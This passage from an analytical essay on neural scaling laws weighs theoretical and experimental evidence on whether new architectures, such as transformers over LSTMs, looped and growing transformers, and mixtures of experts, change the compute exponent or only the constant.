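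That proviso makes their hypothesis less discouraging for inventors than its name suggests. A design without one of the mechanisms could belong to another class, and Liu and Gore hope that studying the present class will lead to better ones. A possible example comes from their treatment of depth. The depth term of the loss would fall as 1/depth³ if successive layers carried out successive steps of one smooth computation instead of averaging out each other's errors. With the other two terms unchanged, the exponent for parameters would rise from 1/3 to 3/7, and the exponent for compute would rise from 1/6 to 3/16, an increase of one eighth. They find that the layers of current models average out errors, and nobody has shown how to build a model at scale whose layers carry out successive steps instead.

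The two language theories also predict different data exponents for current models. Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the text, whereas Liu and Gore predict 1/3 for any ordinary text. Liu and Gore suggest that the language statistics govern early training, while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the softmax governs later training. Part of the gap may come from the fitting, because Cagnetta and colleagues compare slopes on plots of the whole loss, apparently without subtracting a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor nearly halved a fitted exponent for the Pythia models. The two corpora are also a weak test of whether exponents vary with the text, since the predictions for them differ by 0.044 with a combined standard error of about 0.028.

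Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, gives another reason why scaling laws carry over from one system to the next. Lu interprets C in the formula as "logical compute", the work a plain version of the model would need if every operation ran at the same numerical precision. The energy a training run uses is its logical compute divided by an efficiency. Better chips, lower precision and sparsity raise the efficiency without changing the relation between loss and logical compute.

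This sensibly explains why a scaling law survives a change of chip, but it doesn't predict what happens with a new architecture, because Lu takes the exponent as given and a new architecture changes the plain model used as the reference. Extending the idea to architectures would make the law true by definition, since even a thousandfold gain would count as efficiency. And if the efficiency grows with the size of the training run, loss falls faster with each unit of energy used, which for a forecaster amounts to a better exponent.

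### Cases in which design or learning changes the exponent

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) sorts the ways a learning system can affect its own scaling curve. Support is everything the system could represent with unlimited resources, and whatever lies outside it raises the curve's floor. Realized geometry is how the system represents things at a particular budget. Acquisition is how fast and in what order it learns them as the budget grows, and it affects the exponent. Wang also includes interference, which covers the overlap between features in superposition among other things, and the resource path, which is whatever else changes as the budget grows, such as how often the system sees the same text. Wang, who works at a law school, ran no new training experiments, so the framework organises other people's results without adding new evidence.

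In a calculation from the same paper, the data determine the largest possible exponent, and the order of learning determines how far the actual exponent falls below it. Suppose that a task consists of many separate things to learn, and that learning the jth most valuable one reduces the loss by an amount proportional to j^(−1.6). A system that learns them in order of value has an exponent of 0.6, measured against the number of things learned, and no other order gives a higher one. If a system has learned N things, but the most valuable thing it has not learned is at about rank N^0.25, its exponent is between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on how much it has learned beyond that rank.

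*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) solves a simplified two-layer network in which the way of learning changes the exponent. In a "lazy" network, the internal features stay as they were at random initialization, and training only adjusts how much weight each one gets. In a feature-learning network, the features themselves change. The lazy network's loss falls with training time as t^(−s), where s is small for hard tasks, meaning those whose target matches the starting features poorly. Feature learning raises the exponent to 2s/(1 + s) when s is below 1 and has no effect on it otherwise. For example, it raises an exponent of 0.2 to 0.33, but one of 0.8 to only 0.89.

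They consider real datasets to be mostly of the hard kind. They report that experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks, including image classifiers, support the prediction. In the solved model, the exponent for parameters stays the same, so the compute exponent improves by less than the exponent for training time.

Transformers already learn features, so a new architecture can't get this gain again, and in this model the gain at most doubles an exponent. The model does show that two systems with the same data and the same layers can have different exponents because they learn differently. The match between the starting features and the target also depends on the architecture, so a designer can change s even in a network that learns features.

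*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares architectures directly, using artificial sentences generated from random grammars. A starting symbol expands into a few symbols, each of those expands into a few more, and the symbols produced after a fixed number of rounds form the sentence. A network then has to predict the last token from the others. Memorising every possible context would take far too much data, so the efficient approach is to infer the hidden tree of expansions from correlations between tokens, which weaken exponentially with the tokens' distance in the tree.

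A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so it groups neighbouring tokens much as the grammar does and can reuse at every position what it has learned at one. A transformer has to learn from scratch which tokens belong together. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that the convolutional network can therefore exploit stronger correlations, so its performance improves faster with more data. They report confirming this in trained networks.

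Both architectures are standard deep networks trained on the same data by gradient descent, so this is about as clear a theoretical case as there is of architecture changing the rate. But the test is extremely well suited to convolution, because every tree has the same shape, with the same number of branches at each node, unlike real sentences. The 2026 paper on natural language, which shares two authors with this one, says the advantage may not carry over to real text. It also takes the result as a hint that some undiscovered class of architectures and learning algorithms could have larger data exponents than transformers.

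Barkeshli and colleagues report a more tentative change on real text. When they switched to a different rule for scaling the starting values and learning rates with the network's width, the exponent for parameters rose from about 0.35 to 0.50. However, the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, and the exponent for data fell from 0.51 to 0.41. As a result, the exponent that matters for a compute forecast, pq/(p + q), rose only from about 0.21 to 0.22.

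### Does a data-based exponent rule out a better architecture?

According to the data-based theories, the exponent comes from the data. Concluding from this that no architecture can change it requires at least four premises.

1. The property that sets the exponent belongs to the data alone. That is plausible for the two language statistics. It is false for the manifold dimension in the theory of Bahri and colleagues, which belongs to the data as a particular network represents them.

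2. No learner can get past the limit that this property sets. The formula h/(2c) assumes that a model can't use a distant token until its correlation with the next one stands out from sampling noise. On the hierarchical languages, convolutional networks do better than this kind of reasoning allows, and Cagnetta and colleagues accept that it isn't a general limit on learning.

3. A fixed exponent for data means a fixed exponent for compute. It doesn't, because the exponent for parameters could still rise. With q held at Chinchilla's 0.367, doubling p would raise the compute exponent from 0.178 to 0.24, and no value of p could raise it above 0.367.

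4. The new system learns from the same data, with the same objective. A new paradigm need not, and then the old exponent describes a different problem.

The first three premises can fail even for an ordinary new architecture trained on ordinary text, so the inference fails, but a weaker version holds. If a new deep network learns by gradient descent to predict ordinary text, quickly masters short contexts and then improves mainly by using longer ones, its exponent for data should be about the same as a transformer's. State-space models may well fit that description. An unchanged exponent is therefore a reasonable default for designs that resemble present ones, though these theories support that default less as the resemblance weakens.

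They give no more support to anyone confident of a much better exponent. Chinchilla's exponent for data is 0.37. A table of counts reaches an exponent of 1 on random walks because its inventor knew the form of the answer in advance. Nobody knows the corresponding form for language, or whether a network could learn it faster than transformers do.

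## What happened when language-model architectures were compared

Several early experiments that trained different architectures on the same data produced parallel curves, meaning that the exponent was the same and one design needed more data than another by a fixed factor. But these experiments mostly compared similar designs. When researchers compared less similar ones, the exponents differed. The difference looks large between LSTMs and transformers, the comparison that matters most for forecasts, although the evidence comes from very small models.

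### Recurrent networks

Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift a scaling curve without changing its slope. For language, their evidence came only from recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. The researchers trained models on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word dataset and picked the best model size for each amount of data. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a more elaborate relative of the LSTM, all had a data exponent of about 0.066, to within 1%. The four-layer LSTMs had about 1.5% higher loss than the two-layer ones, so at that exponent they needed about 25% more data to reach the same loss.

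The agreement is striking, but the tuning may have helped produce it. When a model's loss began to drift above the power law on the larger subsets, the researchers took this as a sign of bad settings and searched for better ones. That is sensible engineering, but it means a network that really did scale worse would have received extra tuning until it scaled less badly.

Equal exponents for data don't guarantee equal exponents for compute. The size of the best two-layer LSTM grew as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, and the size of the best four-layer LSTM grew as the 0.78 power. If both read their data the same number of times, the four-layer LSTM's exponent for compute would be about 5% lower than the two-layer LSTM's. This small difference would not be visible on a chart with data on the horizontal axis.

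Language models had smooth scaling laws before the transformer, though people sometimes claim otherwise to argue that the transformer was a complete break with the past. Hestness and colleagues published their scaling results half a year after the transformer paper, but none of their language models was a transformer. They cite a 2001 experiment in which Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and the error appears to follow a power law. Rosenfeld's *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) lists more studies that found power laws in the amount of training data. The well-known scaling law for training compute came later and described transformers.

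In the same work that produced that law, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers with the same number of parameters. The LSTMs did as well on tokens near the start of the context but worse on later ones, so they got less out of distant text. According to the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, models with more data improve mainly by using longer contexts, and a network that can't do this should fall further behind as scale increases. But because Kaplan and colleagues matched parameters rather than training compute, their comparison doesn't show how the compute multiplier changes with the budget.

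### Translation models

In a larger test of the accepted view, Bansal and colleagues trained three kinds of translation model, each with about 300 million parameters, on up to 512 million pairs of English and German sentences. The first was a standard transformer, with an encoder that processes the English and a decoder that generates the German. The second replaced the decoder with an LSTM. The third was a single decoder, like GPT, trained to predict the English text as well as the German. The same data exponent, 0.285, closely fitted the results for all three. The fitted constants imply that when data was the bottleneck, the LSTM hybrid needed only about 8% more data to match the standard transformer.

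The experiment was large and careful, but half of the hybrid was still a transformer, so the LSTM never had to find information in the English sentence without attention. The researchers also imposed a shared exponent and judged the fit good, which is a weaker test than fitting each exponent separately and comparing them. They say they don't know whether the result would hold for very different classes of architecture.

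In this one study, changing the data changed the exponent, while a moderate change of architecture had no visible effect on it. Replacing the English half of each pair with a machine translation of the German, a common way to get more training text, lowered the exponent from about 0.27 to about 0.20. Better machine translations improved the constant but did not restore the exponent.

### Ten designs at several sizes

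Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google compared designs that are less alike and got very different results. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), they trained over 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. Other papers had already presented several of these architectures as improvements on the transformer or more efficient substitutes for it. The plain transformer had the best scaling slope of the ten, though it didn't perform best at every size.

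The table gives the loss for four of the designs. Their smallest versions have 16 to 19 million parameters. The largest Performer has 739 million, and the largest versions of the other three have 2.2 to 2.9 billion.

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
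| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer, with a cheaper form of attention | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not given |

At the smallest sizes, the Evolved Transformer did better than the plain Transformer, and the convolutional network showed little sign of a problem. At the largest size, the Evolved Transformer was clearly behind the plain Transformer, and the convolutional network had almost stopped improving. The Performer started behind and fell further behind as the models grew. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture affects only the constant in a scaling law.

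The same data show that loss can be a poor guide to what a new architecture can do. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the encoder, reached a loss of 1.61 with 2.9 billion parameters, and the plain transformer reached the same loss with 738 million. After the same further training, the plain transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer. As Tay and colleagues made it larger, its loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on a reading test also fell, from 77.1 to 27.3.

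I would be more cautious about the ranking of the slopes.

 

Every model trained for the same number of steps, with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, in a setup taken from an earlier transformer project. Settings that suit the plain transformer may have held the other architectures back, especially at larger sizes. Because the number of steps was fixed, the slopes describe larger models trained on the same amount of text, not compute-optimal training. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled up their largest mixture-of-experts model poorly, and it did worse than the next size down. The study is therefore good evidence that slopes can differ between architectures, but weaker evidence that the transformer has the best slope.

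### Newer alternatives to attention

Most of the designs in these experiments have fallen out of use, and developers now train far larger models on far more text. Most later alternatives to the transformer are designed to avoid the heavy computation that attention requires on long texts.

The 2023 paper that introduced Mamba, a state-space model, plots loss against compute for several designs, including transformers built to the GPT-3 and LLaMA recipes, Mamba, and two other substitutes for attention, Hyena and RWKV. On a rough reading of the chart, the worst of these five needs only about 6 times as much compute as the best to reach a given loss, and the curves rarely cross. At its recent growth rate, training compute increases by a factor of 6 in a little over a year.

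In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison between transformers and the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that can be trained in parallel. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had a lower loss at every budget, but the slopes were nearly the same. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM, and at higher ratios the exponents differed by only 0.001 or 0.002.

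Taken literally, the exponents at 22 tokens per parameter mean that the xLSTM's advantage shrinks by about 14% with each tenfold increase in compute. But these exponents were fitted to the whole loss, without subtracting a floor, which makes the better design's slope look shallower. A model with a lower loss is nearer the floor, so its total loss falls more slowly even if the part above the floor shrinks at the same rate. With a floor of 1.8 nats, for example, a model with a loss of 2.55 would appear to have a slope about 4% shallower than that of a model at 2.60, which would explain most of the 6% gap. With a floor near 1.1, roughly Beck and colleagues' estimate for the xLSTM, the effect is only 1% or 2%. It is safest to treat the exponents as about equal.

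The reason for the xLSTM's advantage also suggests that it has a better constant in its scaling law. The best models of both designs fall near a single line relating loss to the number of parameters. The xLSTM uses less compute to pass information between tokens, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. The saving is greater for longer texts, so the multiplier depends on context length as well as the budget.

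Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code, and they took the training recipe for both designs from an earlier xLSTM model. They also could not tune every setting separately for each model size. These are stronger reasons to doubt the exact size of the xLSTM's lead than the similarity of the slopes, because the lead is the more flattering result for their design. They cite two studies from 2024 with broadly similar results. In one, designs whose computation grows only in proportion to text length scaled about as well as transformers, and in the other, hybrids of such designs with transformers did better than transformers alone.

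### LSTMs against transformers

None of these studies measured how the transformer's compute advantage over the older LSTM changes with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues measured this to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. That estimate comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues of hundreds of historical language models.

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text with the same tokenizer. The first was a modern transformer with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The second was a "retro" transformer that reversed four changes made since 2017, to the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The third was an LSTM with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, built using the best practices from just before transformers. They tuned learning rates separately for each family. They then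 took the best loss at each compute budget from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the result.

The compute exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. So the four later changes made little difference to the exponent, while switching from the LSTM to a transformer raised it by nearly 40%. Within the range of the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

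Everything beyond that is extrapolation. At 2017 budgets, the fitted curves give the transformer an advantage of about a factor of 77, somewhat above the 60 that Ho's group attributes to the same transition. At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, replacing an LSTM with a transformer sized by the 2020 advice gives a gain of 352. Switching to Chinchilla's advice on splitting compute between parameters and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements, including mixture-of-experts, multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The LSTM in this calculation already has the best split between parameters and data, so the like-for-like gap between the two architectures is 352 times 3.7, or about 1,300.

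The largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Gundlach and colleagues therefore fitted their curves over roughly a factor of 20 in compute and extrapolated them by a factor of about 65,000. If the gap between the exponents is a quarter larger or smaller and the loss at 10^16 FLOP stays where they measured it, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, as mentioned earlier. Holding the constant in the formula fixed instead gives totals from 17 to 2.16 million, but this overstates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses in the range they tested.

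A quarter of the gap is only 0.0065. In the 2024 study of why Kaplan's and Chinchilla's laws disagree, exponents for transformers alone range from 0.092 to 0.106. Some of that variation comes from data and settings that would affect an LSTM too, so it may partly cancel out in a comparison. Still, an error of 0.0065 in either exponent would not be surprising.

The LSTM's exponent is more likely to be wrong than the transformer's, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. A single setting could make a large difference. When they turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and which older advice recommended, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They also kept every LSTM at one layer, while making the larger transformers deeper. Two-layer LSTMs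 did worse in their tests, but tests at 10^17 FLOP are a poor basis for choosing the design of a network at 10^22.

Another setting may have mattered more. During training, the LSTM's error signal reached back only 32 tokens, although the text came in sequences of 128. Such limits were standard for LSTMs, but they make it harder to learn from distant words, which is where Kaplan and colleagues had found LSTMs weak. Better training might therefore narrow the gap. But sequences of 128 tokens are very short by present standards, and longer ones would have given the transformer more opportunity to outperform the LSTM. The LSTM may also have a higher floor rather than a lower exponent, since experiments with such small models can't distinguish the two. A higher floor would make the true gap at large budgets even bigger than the extrapolated one.

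Other evidence supports the direction of the result. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech. They also cite a 2025 estimate of a 20- to 50-fold advantage for the transformer at around 10^19 FLOP. It is fairly likely that the advantage grows with compute, but how fast it grows is much less certain.

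The rough match with Ho's 22,000 adds little to this, because a reconstruction that could have come out anywhere between 485 and 35,860 was bound to be fairly close to many possible estimates. Ho's estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that estimates like Ho's are biased because developers with better algorithms also tended to use more compute, and that correcting for this could cut the total by about a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would put Ho's estimate at about 2,200, below the reconstruction instead of above it.

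### Which designs get published

The similar slopes in the newer comparisons come from a selected group of designs. Researchers usually drop a design that falls behind at a few hundred million parameters, so nobody compares its scaling curve with the transformer's. The factor of 6 in the Mamba chart is therefore the spread among designs that researchers still thought worth defending in 2023. Tay and colleagues, who tested other people's designs and reported the failures, found a much wider spread. Architecture matters a good deal, but the newer comparisons understate its effect because they leave out most of the bad designs.

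This kind of selection gives less support to someone who expects a much better architecture, because it hides bad designs, and a design that clearly beat the transformer at every size would have been easy to publish. But a company might keep such a design secret, so the public record can lag behind what developers know. Researchers may also have discarded a design that loses at small compute budgets but has a better scaling exponent, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues raise. Researchers first test most new architectures at a scale where a better exponent would barely show, so we can't tell from the literature how many such designs they have discarded.

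### One steeper curve since 2012

If the LSTM result is right, and replacing LSTMs with transformers raised the exponent by about 40%, then the data alone don't determine the exponent, because both networks learned to predict the same text with the same tokenizer. It would also mean that parallel curves among known designs are weak evidence about how the next design will scale. At the end of 2017, when the transformer had already been public for six months, architecture did not appear to affect the slope in the best evidence on language models. That evidence concerned scaling with data, not compute, so it may have been correct. But a forecaster who had used it to predict how transformers would scale with compute would have been wrong.

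The transformer's improvement on the LSTM doesn't imply that another improvement of the same size is possible. The LSTM was known to use distant text poorly, and the transformer fixed that. The xLSTM also avoids most of the old LSTM's disadvantage, in a different way, and has nearly the same exponent as the transformer. We would expect this if designs that use their context well share an exponent and the old LSTM was unusually bad. The result fits the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, though one pair of architectures is weak evidence for it. If the theory is right, another large gain would have to come from fixing a different defect that transformers and their current rivals share.

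One such change in eleven years is very little evidence of how often to expect another. If such changes occur at random and at a constant rate, that record is statistically compatible with anything from one every two years to one every four centuries. With training budgets growing fivefold a year, another 40% increase in the exponent would multiply measured efficiency by about 1.9 each year, nearly as much as the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023.

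## Recent designs reported to improve the exponent

Replacing LSTMs with transformers may have raised the compute exponent by about 40%. The improvements reported in 2026 are far smaller, around 5%, but they come from larger and more carefully tuned experiments. The most detailed study, by Chen, Vegesna, Dahal and Wilson of New York University and Q Labs, appeared in September 2026. At 10^20 FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as their best design to reach the same loss, and the design's advantage grew by roughly a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute.

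### Loops, growth and the boundary operator

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the hidden state, a list of numbers kept for each token. Chen and colleagues divide the stack of layers into three parts of about equal depth, called the prelude, the core and the coda.

In a looped transformer, the hidden state passes through the core several times before it reaches the coda. Every pass uses the same weights, so looping makes the computation deeper without adding parameters. An "untied" version gives each pass its own weights, which makes it an ordinary deeper transformer.

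Growth means adding passes during training. The model starts with two passes through the core and switches to four at a point between half and four-fifths of the way through training. Each token takes less compute before the switch, so the same compute budget covers more tokens. In the untied version, the researchers copy the trained core at the switch and then let the copies diverge. Stacking copies of trained layers is an older technique, but the claim that it improves the exponent is new.

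The hidden state tends to grow as blocks add to it, so each later correction makes less difference. To counter this, the boundary operator rescales the hidden state to a standard size and adds back the prelude's output, both between passes and before the coda. This takes almost no compute.

Chen and colleagues trained eight designs, including some pairs that differ in only one respect. Operator-1 is a standard transformer plus the boundary operator, with the same parameters and compute. Deep Vanilla and Untied-2 have the same blocks, but only Untied-2 has the operator. Loop-2 and Untied-2 differ only in whether the two passes share weights, and Untied-Grow is Untied-2 with growth. The table gives compute multipliers over the standard transformer. The multipliers for Loop-2 and Loop-Grow are calculated from published ratios.

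| Design | Passes through the core | Boundary operator | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Vanilla | as deep as Untied-2 | no | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Operator-1 | 1 | yes | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Loop-2 | 2, shared weights | yes | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Untied-2 | 2, separate weights | yes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Loop-Grow | 2, then 4, shared weights | yes | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Untied-Grow | 2, then 4, separate weights | yes | 1.30 | 1.55 |

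Extra depth and separate weights improve only, or almost only, the constant. The multiplier rises with compute only in the designs with the boundary operator, growth or both. An eighth design, with growth but no operator, showed that growth works without it. On these rounded figures, the operator accounts for about two thirds of the rise in Untied-Grow's multiplier and growth for about one third, although the abstract attributes the biggest changes in the exponent to growth. Looping alone seems to contribute nothing, since Loop-2 does no better than Operator-1.

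On FineWeb, a public collection of web text, the fitted exponents are 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for Untied-Grow. On FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational content, they are 0.1095 and 0.1146. The improvement is about 5% in both cases.

### How firm the difference is

Chen and colleagues calculated the multipliers by interpolating between measured losses, so the rise in the multipliers doesn't depend on an assumed loss floor. But a slightly lower floor for the new designs could still be mistaken for a better exponent.

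How well the baseline was tuned matters more. The rise from 1.30 to 1.55 corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.02 nats at 10^20 FLOP, where the standard transformer still has roughly 1 nat of reducible loss. In Chen and colleagues' own sweeps, halving or doubling the transformer's learning rate raised its loss by about 0.015 nats on average. A badly set learning rate in the largest baseline models could therefore account for most of the reported improvement.

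They took more care over this than most, giving each design its own settings, its own ratio of tokens to parameters and its own rule for lowering the learning rate as models grow. But they fitted that rule on models with 210 to 330 million parameters and extended it to 1.8 billion. For the standard transformer, the learning rate at 1.8 billion would be off by a factor of two only if the rule's exponent were wrong by 0.4. The exponent's standard error was 0.06, so an error that large is unlikely unless the rule itself changes at larger sizes.

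Tuning errors could also favour either the new designs or the standard transformer. Using the standard transformer's settings for Operator-1 erased its advantage in the exponent. When the researchers kept each design's learning rate fixed at all sizes, the looped and growing designs looked better than they should have, because the standard transformer needs the steepest reduction in learning rate as size increases, so its results worsened the most.

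### Why depth might matter more at scale

Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers waste some of their depth, and that larger models waste a larger share. Some blocks barely change the prediction, and the operator is meant to make them useful. Others contribute little early in training, when the network is still learning simple patterns, and growth avoids using compute on them until later. Because compute-optimal models get deeper as compute budgets grow, removing either kind of waste would save more at larger budgets.

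To check this, they read the model's prediction after each block and recorded the first block where it was close to the final output. At 10^20 FLOP, that was block 20 in Deep Vanilla and block 24 in Untied-2, even though both have the same number of blocks. In Untied-Grow it was block 36. The measure is crude, since later blocks can still refine a prediction that is already close. In a better test, they made the models wider while keeping their depth fixed. The operator's gain then became a constant factor, as the explanation predicts.

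This result is also hard to extrapolate far, because the exponent improves only if models keep getting deeper. With the study's proportions, depth grows as about the sixth root of compute, so a design with 53 blocks at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP would have nearly 240 at 10^25. Nobody has shown that the operator and growth still work at that depth.

The result is evidence against the fixed exponents of *Neural Scaling Universality*, at least over this range of compute. But the theory allows a better exponent in networks that use their depth differently, and a 5% gain fits that exception reasonably well.

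### The 7.4-billion-parameter test

Chen and colleagues tested their extrapolation by training an Untied-Grow model with about eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The model grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters during training, and its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. They also forecast a score of 0.384 on CORE, the average score on 22 language tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The model scored 0.387.

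That is a good forecast for a scaling law, but it tests only the new design's half of the comparison. Chen and colleagues did not train a standard transformer at the same budget, so the 1.8-fold advantage they report there comes from comparing two fitted curves. If the reducible loss at that budget is between 0.6 and 1 nat, a 1.8-fold advantage amounts to only 0.04 to 0.07 nats. The forecast missed by 0.03 nats, a large fraction of that difference. The new design did better than forecast, but a standard transformer might have done so too.

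In the same run, the model matched the estimated CORE score of GPT-3 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2020, with about 19 times less compute (1.23 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 2.31 × 10^22), which the abstract rounds to 20. However, the new model also had newer training data and a newer optimizer, and the GPT-3 score comes from a separate evaluation. Compared with the researchers' own standard transformer, the new architecture needs 1.8 times less compute to reach the same loss, which leaves a factor of about ten for everything else that changed. Its projected advantage on test scores is larger, at 2.5 to 3.5 times, which would leave a factor of five to eight. Switching the training data from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu alone reduces the compute needed to reach the GPT-3 scores by an estimated factor of 1.5 to 1.6, nearly as much as the new architecture does for loss. Chen and colleagues call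 the comparison with GPT-3 indicative rather than controlled.

Their fitted laws give a 2.7-fold advantage over a standard transformer at 10^25 FLOP, the scale of a large commercial run. The advantage grows from 1.8-fold to 2.7-fold over slightly less than four tenfold increases in compute, or about 11% per tenfold increase. With compute budgets growing fivefold a year, that adds about 8% a year to efficiency. The whole 2.7-fold saving equals about seven months of compute growth, and at the same rate it would not reach tenfold until around 10^37 FLOP. If the result is right, the received view that architecture never changes the exponent is wrong, but this change would barely alter a forecast.

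### Other evidence on looped transformers

Several other groups published scaling laws for looped transformers in 2026, and their results appear to conflict because they compare looping with different alternatives. According to *SMELT* (2026), itself one of these studies, Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis found that running a block r times is worth only about r^0.46 separate blocks. Two passes would then be worth about 1.4 blocks but use as much compute as two, so a looped model does worse than an ordinary one with the same compute. Prairie and colleagues found that the best number of loops rises with compute, but they held the number of parameters fixed, as a developer might have to if the model must fit on a small device. In that case, the alternative to more loops is more training text rather than a larger model.

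In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both situations with nearly 600 training runs. They describe a looped model by its effective size, which is the size of an ordinary model that reaches the same loss after the same amount of text. In their fit, two passes through the looped block add as much effective size as about 1.9 separate copies of it, four add as much as 2.5 copies, and no number of passes adds more than about 3 copies would. With the size held fixed, the best number of loops rises slowly with compute, eventually as its 0.24 power. With the size free to vary, an ordinary transformer does best at every compute budget. A model with two loops needs about 3% more compute to match it, one with four needs 43% more, and one with eight needs 2.4 times as much.

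In direct comparisons at three budgets, the two-loop model came within 0.008 nats of the ordinary one with 27% to 32% fewer parameters. This agrees well with the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that Loop-2 and Operator-1 were nearly equal and that between one and two passes was best on fresh text. Both groups find that looping saves memory but not compute.

Xiong and colleagues' formula multiplies the size of the looped block by a factor that depends only on the number of loops. This automatically gives every loop setting the same compute exponent, so their work is not evidence that looping leaves the exponent unchanged. They cite Chen and colleagues' study but don't replicate it, because they don't test growth.

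The results differ when text is scarce. When Chen and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens repeated ten times, the best number of passes through the looped layers rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Enlarging the model took 2.2 times as much compute as adding loops to reach the same loss, even after they retuned the larger models to limit overfitting. They think overfitting depends on the number of stored parameters, which looping doesn't increase. With only four repetitions of the text, the best number of passes stayed between one and two.

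*SMELT*, by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, reports that looping itself improves the exponent in mixture-of-experts models. The looped model passes the hidden state through the middle half of its layers twice. The researchers made the network narrower to offset the extra compute, then added experts to restore the lost parameters. The looped model therefore closely matched its baseline in compute per token, total parameters and the memory needed for long texts. A looped model without experts can't be matched this way, which may explain why looping did worse in the earlier comparisons.

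The fitted compute exponent rose about 5.5%, from 0.237 to 0.250. Depending on how sparse the models were, this saved 7% to 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP and 15% to 18% at 10^21. These savings correspond to a compute multiplier that grows by 9% or 10% over a tenfold increase in compute, close to the rate in Chen and colleagues' study. The researchers also extrapolate beyond their data to a saving of 20% to 24% at 10^22, but the 95% interval extends to zero at two of the three sparsity levels.

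Two groups with quite different designs have reported similar improvements, which makes a small gain in the exponent more plausible. The two results don't confirm each other, however, because *SMELT* tests looping without growth, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments looping alone brought no gain. The looped and unlooped models in *SMELT* also used the same optimizer settings, without the separate tuning that Chen and colleagues found decisive. Wang points out that the looped models also differ from their baseline in width, number of experts and attention, so the reported improvement is the effect of all these changes combined.

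### Mixtures of experts and the Muon optimizer

Scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models add a variable that describes the experts. It can be their number, their size (as in a 2024 law by Krajewski and colleagues for many small experts) or the sparsity S, the share of the model that stays inactive for each token. *SMELT* uses

L = E + A(1 − S)^b / F^a + K/D^c

where F is the compute per token and D the number of tokens. The exponent for total compute is ac/(a + c), which doesn't contain S. In a law of this kind, greater sparsity improves only the constant as long as S stays the same at every budget.

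If developers use sparser models at larger budgets, 1 − S shrinks as compute grows, and the loss falls faster than it would at any fixed sparsity. Changing the design with the budget therefore gives a better exponent, even though each fixed design has the same one. This could explain why the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers grows with compute in two of the estimates mentioned earlier, even though the laws fitted to these models share exponents. However, *SMELT* leaves its fully active models out of the fit because including them made it worse for the sparse ones, so its law can't be used to determine how the advantage over a dense model grows.

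In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, a Meta AI study, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) fit a single scaling law to both sparsity and looping. They report that a looped mixture-of-experts model matched an unlooped one about twice its size on reasoning tests when both were trained with the same compute. This is a reduction in parameters, like the one Xiong and colleagues found, and gives little information about the exponent.

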